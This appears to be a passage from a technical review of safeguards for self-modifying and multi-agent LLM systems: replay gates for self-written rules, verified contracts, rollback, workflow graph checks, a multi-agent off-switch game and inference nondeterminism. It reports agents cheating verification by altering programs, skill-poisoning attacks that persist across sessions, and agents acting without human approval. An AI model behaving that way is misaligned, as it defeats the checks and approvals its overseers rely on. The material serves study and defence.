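Users of some recent models cannot set the temperature either. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5). They report that the services they used offered no temperature control for any of these models, so they ran every task four times. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an ordinary agent using GPT-5.6 Terra solved 50% of the tasks on the first attempt but only 36%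 on all four. The owner of such a system cannot request greedy decoding, so they could not make runs repeat exactly even if the server had no rounding differences, and can only measure how much the runs vary.

### Changes that carry over into later sessions

An agent that can write to its own files can save a change for later sessions to load. The change may be a rule (a standing instruction), a memory of a fact or event, a skill (a saved procedure), or new code for the harness. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that change harness code. The Darwin Gödel Machine maintains a population of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and keeps versions according to how well they do on later tasks. Harness-R1 trains a model to turn batches of an agent's failures into patches for its harness. An agent that edits its rules while in use has no fixed stopping point,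 unlike AOrchestra's instruction-rewriting loop, which ended after five rounds.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey, describe the process as a loop. In simplified form:

*A*<sub>t</sub> → trace → feedback → candidate changes → selected change → *A*<sub>t+1</sub>

*A*<sub>t</sub> stands for everything the agent carries from one session to the next: model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. Running the agent produces a trace, and evaluating the trace gives feedback. The system uses the trace and the feedback to propose changes, then commits one or none. The resulting agent, *A*<sub>t+1</sub>, produces the next trace, so each change affects the evidence used for the next one.

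Suppose the payment-code agent misses a tax fault and saves the rule "check the tax tables first". In later sessions it opens the tax files first and finds some small faults there, partly because that is where it looks. These faults seem to support the rule, so the agent strengthens it to "refund complaints are usually tax faults". Each step looks reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the agent now reaches the refund function late or not at all, so it sees less evidence against the rule.

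Chen and colleagues warn that storing only successful experiences leaves out the failures, refusals and corrections that show where a rule stops applying. Some systems let the evaluator change along with the agent, so a rising score may reflect an easier test.

The survey also collects measurements of how saved material affects agents later. In a benchmark called PASB, twelve models decided which claims from a conversation to store. The later failure rate averaged 71.9% in episodes where the agent had stored something and 45.0% where it had not. Because the agents chose when to save, the two groups may have differed in other ways. SkillMisevo-Bench mixed malicious tasks into the experience that agents learned from. All 21 configurations tested wrote unsafe skills, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session.

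### Testing a change on past cases

A gate can separate the agent that proposes a change from the software that decides whether to keep it. The Self-Healing Harness of Tayebati and colleagues does this for rules:

1. An evaluator scores every turn between 0 and 1 on measures such as task completion. The harness reacts if the score has gone ten turns without a real gain and has never reached 0.5, or if it falls more than 0.15 below its best value so far.
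2. The harness then runs more detailed checks. If they also find a failure, such as a wrong tool call, it stores the session as a case for replay. It also leaves the agent a notice.
3. The agent reads the notice and writes a candidate rule, which takes effect provisionally.
4. The harness replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which something had worked. The new rule is in the agent's context during these replays.
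5. The harness promotes the rule, so that later sessions keep it, or retires it.

The decision in the last step depends on Δ<sub>j</sub>(*s*), the new score minus the old score on measure *j* in session *s*. In at least one of the failed sessions, Δ must reach 0.05 on the measure the rule is meant to improve. It must also stay above −0.05 on every measure in every replayed session. If the tax rule raised task completion from 0.40 to 0.60 in a failed session but lowered tool correctness from 0.90 to 0.80 in a protected one, the harness would retire the rule.

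Promoted rules are text outside the model, so a person can read them, see which case justified each one, and remove them without retraining. A second check replays all the stored cases with every active rule applied to detect drops of 0.05 or more.

Tayebati and colleagues ran the four models on four sets of tasks, once with the harness and once without. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness promoted 1,244 of them. It rejected 383 of the others because of their replay results. Of those 383, 211 (55%) had improved the case they were written for but damaged something that used to work. A system that kept every rule that improved its target case would have kept all 211. Some of this damage may be due to chance, because agents vary from run to run and the study did not measure how often a repeated replay gives the same result.

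The gate's effect on the agent's performance is less clear. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. In the clearer of the two, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 over 166 tasks. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepted every rule immediately, so the gain might come from having rules at all rather than from the gate. The agent with the harness cost 1.72 times as much to run as the ordinary agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

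Some tasks are hard to replay. For Terminal-Bench, replaying a task would have meant rebuilding the whole environment for each candidate rule, so the harness instead checked the next three sessions and promoted a rule if the original failure stopped or became rarer. This weaker check includes no protected cases, and it retired no rules in the four Terminal-Bench runs.

Rules that pass the checks individually can still reduce performance when combined. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a set of long tasks that use several applications, the harness started 0.017 ahead of the ordinary agent. By the last quarter of the run it was 0.016 behind, and the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have given conflicting guidance or crowded the context, but it is unclear from the data which. The second check was unlikely to catch this decline because it covers only stored cases and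 tests for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case.

For a rule promoted by replay, the gate guarantees only that no measured score fell by 0.05 or more in the few sessions it replayed. This guarantee depends on the agent being unable to edit the evaluator, the gate or the stored cases. Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent is not adversarial, so they do not defend against one that saves its changes through another channel or writes a rule whose harm none of the scores measure. The gate also does not detect harm in situations outside the replayed cases.

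### Proving that a contract always holds

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *SEVerA* (2026), Banerjee, Xu and colleagues describe a system in which one model, the planner, repeatedly writes and improves agent programs. A person supplies a precondition Φ, which describes valid inputs, and a postcondition Ψ, which every output has to satisfy. The system accepts a new program *f* only after proving that

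for every input *x*, if Φ(*x*) holds, then Ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds.

The planner writes its programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the verifier cannot complete the proof, it reports the failing part of the program and the planner tries again.

Verifying the language models that such a program calls is impractical, so SEVerA gives each call a contract and wraps the call in ordinary code that checks the model's output against it. If the output passes, the code returns it. If not, the code prompts the model again with a list of the conditions that the output broke. After a fixed number of attempts, it runs a fallback, a short program that calls no model and that the verifier has already proved correct. The call therefore meets its contract whatever the model produces, so further training of the model cannot break the proof.

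In one set of tasks, the agent adds annotations to a program so that Dafny can verify it. Agents sometimes cheat by altering the program itself. SEVerA's contract requires the output to match the original apart from the annotations. The fallback returns the original unchanged, which is safe but adds no annotations. For the shop, a contract might require a patch to change only files in the payment folder, with an empty patch as the fallback.

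Banerjee and colleagues report no contract violations on any of their four kinds of task. The annotation agent succeeded on 97.0% of the programs in its test, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. They argue that contracts also help performance, because the verifier discards bad candidate programs early.

The theorem assumes that the checkers and other library functions that people supply are correct, have no side effects and always finish, and SEVerA does not verify any of this. If the function that compares two programs overlooks some kind of edit, an agent can make that edit and still satisfy the contract. People also have to write the property as a condition that software can evaluate, such as "changes only annotations", which excludes properties like "fixes the customer's problem".

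### Undoing a change

A change that passed a test or a proof may still turn out badly, and then someone has to remove it. Sah and colleagues' EvoUndo accepts a change only if it comes with a tested way back. Let *s* be the state of the harness before the change *m*. A capture program *w* first records the parts of *s* that matter, and a recovery program *u* must later be able to use this record to restore the original state:

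*u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*)) ≃ *s*

The sign ≃ means the prompts, tools, settings and files match, ignoring details such as timestamps. The full version also gives *u* a list of resources the change opened, such as network connections.

Suppose an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the harness contains only the 60, so the capture program has to record the 30 before the change. A recovery program that always wrote 30 would be wrong on a machine where the timeout had been 45, or where nobody had set one. EvoUndo therefore tests the full sequence of capture, change and recovery from many starting states. In the main study, recovery had to succeed in all ten states used during development, at least 19 of 20 hidden states of a similar kind, and at least 19 of 20 hidden states with a different structure.

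A change that improves an agent cannot always be undone. Sah and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b write one change for each of 600 tasks. Of these changes, 478 improved the agent's capability, but 197 of the 478 (41%) failed the recovery test.

The researchers then kept those 197 changes fixed and let the model revise only the capture and recovery programs. With a basic set of recovery commands and rough error reports, it repaired none of them. With the same commands and more precise error reports, it repaired 38. With the rough reports but a larger set of commands, which could also restore files, event listeners and the order of processing steps, it repaired 180. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the model lacked the necessary commands.

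Sah and colleagues found that, where possible, saving a copy of the affected part of the state beforehand and restoring it worked better than EvoUndo. When other changes had affected different parts of the state, copies recovered 300 of 300 cases and EvoUndo recovered 243. When other changes had affected the same part, copies recovered 159 and EvoUndo recovered 131. EvoUndo is meant for cases in which exact copies are unavailable or insufficient, but the study does not show that it works better in those cases.

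EvoUndo guarantees that changes to the harness can be undone, and it tests this on a sample of states. A harmful change can pass if it is easy to undo. Recovery also does not extend to outside services, so stopping an email prompted by a faulty rule requires a monitor on individual actions.

Saved material can also spread into other saved material. Chen and colleagues cite SkillJack, an attack that plants bad records for an agent to turn into skills. In 80% of cases, the attack through the skill still worked after the original records were deleted. A complete rollback therefore requires finding every summary, skill and workflow that came from the faulty item.

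Few benchmarks test this. In a survey drawing on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on deciding what an agent may store and when it may use it, but little on repairing what has already spread. They compared twelve families of benchmarks and individual studies, including SEVerA. Tests of rollback were partial in two families and mostly absent in the other ten, and none of the twelve tested whether a user could challenge a stored item. The comparison covers selected studies and does not estimate how common such tests are in the field. They also recommend that a gate should check a change's source, scope and permissions before considering how useful it is. They present this as a requirement that follows from known failures, because no one has yet established a complete defence of this kind.

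Gates can also have drawbacks that take time to appear. SafeEvolve, one of the defences in the survey, repairs unsafe skills and retires those linked to bad outcomes. In two configurations, it reduced the rate of successful attacks carried over into fresh sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. Success on harmless tasks barely changed while the agent was learning, from 58.4% to 58.0%, but in the fresh sessions it fell from 53.3% to 40.7%.

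## What can be proved before a run starts

Gates and rollback deal with a change after someone has proposed it. The owner of the payment-code system might want a stronger guarantee before a run starts that no configuration the orchestrator could choose will do serious harm.

### Too many configurations to test

The payment-code orchestrator can give each sub-agent any of 192 combinations of model and tools, which makes about 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> combinations for all five. Trying each one once, at one test per second, would take about 8,300 years, so a test suite can only sample them. A suite of 10,000 tests would cover about one in 26 million. The wording of the instructions adds far more possibilities, since even 20 words drawn from a list of 1,000 can form 10<sup>60</sup> strings, though most of them are nonsense. Because models sample their answers, a combination that passes once may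 also fail the next time.

A rule can cover much more of the configuration space than testing can. If no sub-agent may have both the order database and web search, 48 of the 64 tool sets remain, which leaves 144 combinations per sub-agent and about 6.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> for five sub-agents. The rule excludes 76% of all combinations, and the harness can apply it just by reading five tool lists. So the size of the space is a much bigger obstacle to testing than to proof, provided the property depends on something simple that every configuration has, such as a tool list.

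### The undecidability argument

Some researchers argue that proof is hopeless too. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, start from the claim that an agent with external memory and repeated tool use is Turing-complete. This means that, given unlimited time and storage, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. A result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 says that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, and the argument reduces the safety of agents to it:

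1. Suppose a checker *V* could examine any agent and always say correctly whether it will ever take a forbidden action, such as deleting all the files.
2. Take any program *M* and input *w*, and build an agent with the instruction "run *M* on *w*, and if *M* stops, delete all the files".
3. If *V* calls this agent unsafe, *M* stops. If *V* calls it safe, *M* never stops.
4. *V* would therefore solve the halting problem, so *V* cannot exist.

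The proof holds even if a language model is bad at simulating programs, because an agent with a tool for running code could follow the instruction exactly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves a similar result: no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever breaking a set of rules about accepting shutdown and correction.

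Shi and colleagues' theorem implies neither of the conclusions they draw from it: that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, and that fixed permissions are structurally incapable of governing agents.

Real runs are finite. AOrchestra allows ten attempts of up to 50 steps each, and a harness can put a time limit on every tool call. Such limits make it possible in principle to compute whether an agent deletes the files within 500 steps, by working through every output the model might give and every result the tools might return, but this would take far too long in practice. Nayebi's result is more hopeful, since a randomised check over a fixed number of steps takes time that grows only polynomially with the length of the agent's description. But that result counts an agent as safe only if its chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, and a check that works by sampling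 runs cannot distinguish zero from one in a billion.

The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A check is sound if everything it passes really has the property, and complete if it passes everything that has the property. Engineers often give up completeness to get soundness. The ban on combining the order database with web search rejects some sub-agents that would never have leaked anything, but it works without predicting what any of them will do. Similarly, under SEVerA's contracts, the planner discards any program that the verifier cannot prove correct, including some that may be correct.

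Repeated runs also give an estimate of risk. If failures occur independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 0.05, so 300 clean runs are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, *n* clean runs support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. This method is useful for common failures but impractical for very rare ones, since showing that a system meets the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take about three billion clean hours. The estimate also holds only for tasks like those in the sample, and an attacker can choose an unusual one.

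Finally, blocking an action does not require predicting it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it. Any breach of such a rule must show up at a definite point in a single run, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A monitor can therefore enforce "No change goes live without approval" but not "Every complaint eventually gets an answer", because the answer might still come. In the halting example, nobody can say in general whether the agent will try to delete the files, but a harness that refuses every delete command keeps them safe either way.

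Several of Shi and colleagues' claims still hold. No procedure can settle the question for every possible agent, and by the same reasoning no filter can catch every malicious instruction hidden in a text while letting every harmless one through. Their most practical point is that the same permission can serve different purposes. An agent with permission to read email may use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links. Checking one step at a time can therefore miss harm that consists entirely of permitted steps. They propose comparing the trust score the system currently gives the agent with a score for how destructive the action could be, and asking a person when the margin is small. Someone can assign the destructiveness score before any run, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that risk cannot be quantified in advance.

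### Checking a workflow as a graph

When people fix the order of steps beforehand, a program can check every path through them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads workflow definitions from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and turns each into a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call, a human approval or a router that chooses the next step, and each arrow is a permitted move from one step to another.

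For the shop, the graph might have the steps "find the fault", "edit", "run the tests", "developer approves" and "publish", in that order, with an arrow from failed tests back to "edit". Suppose a programmer later adds a shortcut from "run the tests" to "publish" for small changes. Agentproof temporarily removes every human step and searches the graph from the start. If the search still reaches "publish", some path avoids approval, and Agentproof prints that path. It also checks for steps with no way forward, loops with no way out and tool steps that do not list their tools.

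The tool also checks rules about order. It turns each rule into a small machine with a fixed number of states, then searches over pairs consisting of a step in the workflow and a state of the rule. Take the rule "within three steps of reading customer data, anonymise it", and a path that goes from reading orders to finding the fault, editing and testing:

| Step in the workflow | State of the rule |
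|---|---|
| Read orders | Three steps left |
| Find the fault | Two steps left |
| Edit | One step left |
| Run the tests | Broken |

With *V* steps and *Q* rule states, there are at most *V* × *Q* pairs, so the search always ends. It follows every arrow, whatever a model might decide at a router, so if it never reaches a broken state, no path through the graph can break the rule. For the same reason, it also raises false alarms about paths that no real run would take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how common these false alarms are.

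The researchers tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves and seeded with known mistakes. The tool found all the structural defects, which affected five workflows. In one, the drafting step was not connected to the sending step, so ordinary emails would silently stop there. Ten of the 18 had no human approval step, though some of those did low-risk work that arguably didn't need one. The search also found that one email workflow could skip human review on a path that none of its ten random traces took. Structural checks on a graph of 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second. Because the defects were planted, these results show what the tool can detect but not how often real workflows have such faults.

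The rule behind the email finding, "a draft must be followed by a review", is weaker than it sounds. By the published definition, a run breaks it only if a second draft comes before the review of the first, so a run that drafts one email and ends without a review complies. A similar rule in the paper requires approval after a deployment, so it would not stop an unapproved one. An owner who wants approval first needs the check that removes the human steps. That check can also fail in LangGraph, where the tool identifies a human step by looking for "human" in its name. It would miss an approval step called "sign-off", and could presumably mistake a model call with a misleading name for a human step.

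Mistakes in writing rules are a general problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent behaviour. It cites a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems from English into a formal language. The output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but a proof about a mistranslated rule will still look like a proof about the intended one.

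Agentproof's guarantee covers only the graph it has checked. If the system adds an agent or changes a transition during the run, the guarantee no longer applies unless someone checks the new graph. Dantas and colleagues found that 15 of the 38 studies check plans before execution and that most of these need a finite graph fixed beforehand, whereas most deployed agents plan as they go.

An orchestrator that composes each sub-agent afresh can still be drawn as a graph, with a single step, "start a sub-agent with any tools from the pool", that repeats until the orchestrator finishes. A check on this graph is sound but crude. If the pool contains a publishing tool, the check will always report that a sub-agent could publish without approval. If only ordinary code can publish, and that code runs after a developer has approved, the check passes whatever the orchestrator writes. Such a proof is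 about the harness and the tool pool, which people chose before the run.

### When a model writes the workflow

A workflow script from Claude Code, or a plan from the Conductor, exists before the first sub-agent starts, which restores much of what a graph check needs. A program could examine the script for forbidden combinations of tools or missing approval steps, and refuse to run it if it finds any. This check would have to run automatically on every new script, and again whenever the system rewrites its plan during the run.

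Part of the condition cannot be proved before a run starts. Claude Code's scripts are ordinary JavaScript, so no tool can work out every path through every possible script, and a sound check has to assume the worst wherever it cannot determine what a script will do. The graph also shows each sub-agent as one step, although the sub-agent makes its own choices within that step.

In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows for answering questions about AI papers, in a format with explicit steps and variables. A model then annotated each step with what it requires and what it should establish, and the proof checker Lean checked whether earlier steps supply what later ones require. Of the 40 workflows, 21 failed. Only 8 failed when the researchers removed the rules that apply to a workflow as a whole, so 13 had faults that only those rules caught.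 In one typical fault, the workflow judged each answer to a multiple-choice question with its earlier judgements still in view, so they could influence later ones. In a workflow for repairing software, the step that verified a repair needed evidence that its context did not include.

The researchers state that their proof assumes the model can do a step correctly if the step has what it needs. A workflow that passes the check is consistent, but its steps may still go wrong. On 50 hard software faults, workflows that passed solved 58.3% on average across five models, and workflows that failed solved 43.5%. On 100 questions about papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each group contained only three workflows per benchmark, so some of the difference may come from which ones the researchers happened to draw. The annotations seem fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues found 36 errors among 1,460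 annotations in the 12 workflows they tested, and correcting them changed no verdicts.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Checking each sub-agent separately can miss what they do together. The shop's ban on combining the order database with web search applies to each sub-agent individually, so one can have the database and another can have web search. Suppose the first reports a customer's name and address to the orchestrator, which copies them into the second one's instruction as background, and the second types them into a search engine. Every sub-agent has kept the rule, but the customer's data has left the shop. To prevent this, the owner needs a rule about how information moves through the whole team. Dantas and colleagues list this kind of gap among the field's open problems, along with collusion and failures that spread from agent to agent.

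Willingness to accept shutdown can also disappear in a group of agents. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the standard model, the off-switch game, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to the person and switching off is worth 0, but the agent is unsure of *u*. If the person always judges correctly, waiting yields the larger of *u* and 0, so it is never worse than the other two options.

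People make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use a person who approves with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*/β</sup>), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent that is very unsure should wait, and one that is confident and has an unreliable supervisor should not.

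For example, a company might have two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent, and one manager with an off switch. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The threshold is 0.5, so either agent on its own would wait. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the joint value is 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*u*<sub>2</sub>. The table shows what each agent expects to gain, with agent 1's figure first.

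| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from acting, so it acts. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Agent 1 then expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, so it still acts. Both campaigns launch without approval, and each agent expects less than if both had waited. This is the game's only pure equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices from which neither agent gains by changing alone. In effect, each agent acts to avoid the risk that the manager will run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

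The change is so sharp because the threshold falls when agent 2 acts. The relevant quantity for agent 1 is then the difference its own campaign makes, which is 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> = 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> − 0.4*u*<sub>2</sub>. This difference has mean 0.384 and variance 0.32, so the threshold falls to 0.16. An agent that was just within the threshold when acting alone is now well outside it.

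An earlier version of the paper has a milder example, with payoffs chosen for illustration. Two countries' defence systems detect a cyber threat. Each gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues find two equilibria, in which either both wait or both act. If switching off is not a serious option, a system should wait whenever it estimates that the other is more than one-third likely to wait. Whether people keep control then depends on what the systems expect of each other, which inspecting only one of them would not reveal.

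Corrigibility does carry over when the joint value is *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>, because the other agent's contribution is the same whichever option an agent picks and so cancels out. Agents that would each wait alone then also wait together, however many there are. Agrawal and colleagues call this case knife-edge, since adding a constant to the joint value can break it. With a bonus of 0.15 for running both, an agent with a mean of 0.4 moves to 0.55, which is past the threshold of 0.5, and no longer waits. An agent with a mean of 0.2 moves only to 0.35 and still waits, so agents with some margin can remain corrigible under small departures from the additive case.

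The model assumes that agents calculate expected values, know one another's beliefs, choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Nobody has shown that language models behave this way. The model also assumes that every agent can act without approval. In the payment-code system, a sub-agent without a publishing tool cannot publish, whatever it believes about the other sub-agents.

### A guarantee for agents that start other agents

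Nayebi tries to preserve corrigibility by building it into what the agent values. The agent has five goals, in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Each goal has a weight, α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub>, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. An advertising agent built like this would not stop waiting in order to gain 0.02, because it values deference in itself.

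The result extends to agents that start other agents over *T* rounds. A failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible in any round. The theorem bounds its probability:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε × *C* × (1 + γ<sup>−1</sup> + γ<sup>−2</sup> + … + γ<sup>−(*T*−1)</sup>)

Here ε combines the error in learning the five goals with the error in planning, *C* is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider, and γ is how much the next round counts relative to the current one.

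The bound weakens quickly as the run gets longer. The theorem requires three safety margins all to exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is at least the sum of the four largest weights. The smallest margin is at most α<sub>4</sub>, and *B* is more than 4α<sub>4</sub>, so this condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, meaning the agent cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one. The sum in brackets then exceeds 400 million for a run of ten rounds. Unless the errors are almost zero, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out.

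The theorem also assumes that every new agent receives exactly the same five goals as the agent that started it. An orchestrator such as AOrchestra cannot install values in a model that another company trained. If someone tampers with a descendant's goals, the undecidability result applies again, and no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever resist correction. The results are best read as a list of requirements for such a guarantee: known values, exact inheritance and very small errors. Nayebi says they are not a ready-made solution for current language models. The proof also covers only one agent and its descendants, not interactions between agents with different goals.

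### How errors add up

Some properties of a team follow from its parts by simple arithmetic. Suppose *n* workers each handle a separate part of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and one error is enough to spoil the result. The chance that one worker gets its part right is 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the job fails with probability

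1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Now add a central checker that catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors. A worker's error survives only if it occurs and escapes the checker, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). The job then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives both formulas and gives the example of three coding agents with *p* = 0.1. The job fails 27.1% of the time without a checker and about 14.3% of the time with one that catches half the errors. The table extends this to other team sizes with the same *p*.

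| Workers | No checker | Checker catches 50% | Checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% | 63% |

A checker that halves the risk of failure for a team of three workers makes almost no difference for a team of 100. To keep a team of 100 at the 10% failure rate of a single worker, the checker would have to catch about 99% of errors.

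The independence assumption is doubtful for agents that use the same model or share a memory. In the extreme case, all five workers in the shop go wrong together whenever they read the same outdated tax rate, and the job fails only 10% of the time instead of 41%. But a checker that compares the workers' answers will miss such an error, and one that uses the same model may make the same error, so *d* is lowest for the errors that matter most. The formula also assumes that the checker never spoils a correct answer.

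Nobody can work out *p* or *d* from a workflow before it runs, either. Experiments on teams have measured how far errors multiply in practice, and the only way to estimate either number for a particular system is to run the same task many times.

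## How much repeated runs differ, and what a fixed procedure changes

A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, so two runs can diverge at a single model call. An agent that makes fifty calls in a row has fifty chances to get a different answer and act on it.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004 after each addition and rounds it to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 1000 and the second comes to 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. In a real model the differences are usually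 tiny, but each token takes billions of additions.

The order depends on how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests in one batch to make better use of its graphics processor (GPU). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU adding up rows of four numbers. If the batch contains a single row, the GPU splits it between two processing units, each of which adds two of the numbers. If the batch contains four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

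Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rules out another cause that many engineers blamed for differences in ordinary model calls, a race between the GPU's processing units in which the order of addition depends on which unit finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results every time. The server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers, but no user controls what the other users send. Different hardware, software versions or numbers of GPUs can also change the arithmetic.

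A rounding difference changes a greedy answer only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

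### Making a model call repeat exactly

One remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They are slower, because they can't always divide the work in the fastest way. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improving one kernel.

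Other measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports negligible overhead when the model is writing its answer, using special kernels that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for its own model. The slowdown seems to depend heavily on how much engineering goes into one model and one type of GPU.

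Batch-invariant kernels also slow down users who do not need them. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, the server produced 931 tokens per second. If just one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, leaves the fast kernels in place and checks the output afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way.
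2. It computes the same positions again in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is the same every time.
3. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, along with the checker's own next token.
4. It discards the rest and continues from there.

LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second when one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer. It recomputed 11% of the tokens in the worst of eight workloads when every request needed one.

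Padding is a simpler alternative. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore process each prompt on its own, then pad the batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model writes its answer. This handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a similar method with 256 slots, which wastes computation when few users are active.

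A server in deterministic mode can still compute different scores for the same prompt. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four deterministic configurations of two server programs, SGLang and vLLM. They varied the batch size, the way the server split up a long prompt, and whether it reused saved work from an earlier request. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores for every possible next token in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch changes the answer only if it changes which token the server picks, so these modes may still be good enough for many uses. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a computer-checked proof that these variations cannot change the scores, assuming that the compiler and a few other components are correct. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons,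 and it ran faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

A call can repeat exactly without greedy decoding, even at temperature 1, if the scores are identical and the server draws its random numbers from a stored starting value, called a seed. The owner of the payment-code system could in principle run the models on such a server and give every call a seed. But to repeat the whole run, the owner would also have to keep the tool results and the order in which parallel sub-agents finish the same. A web search may give different results the next day, and the order in which sub-agents finish can change what the orchestrator reads first.

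### How small differences grow over a run

If a path is long, even a very consistent agent rarely follows it twice. Suppose an agent makes its usual choice at each step with probability 0.98. If the choices are independent, the chance that it follows its usual path for *n* steps is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Number of choices | Chance that the whole path matches |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
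| 250 | 0.6% |

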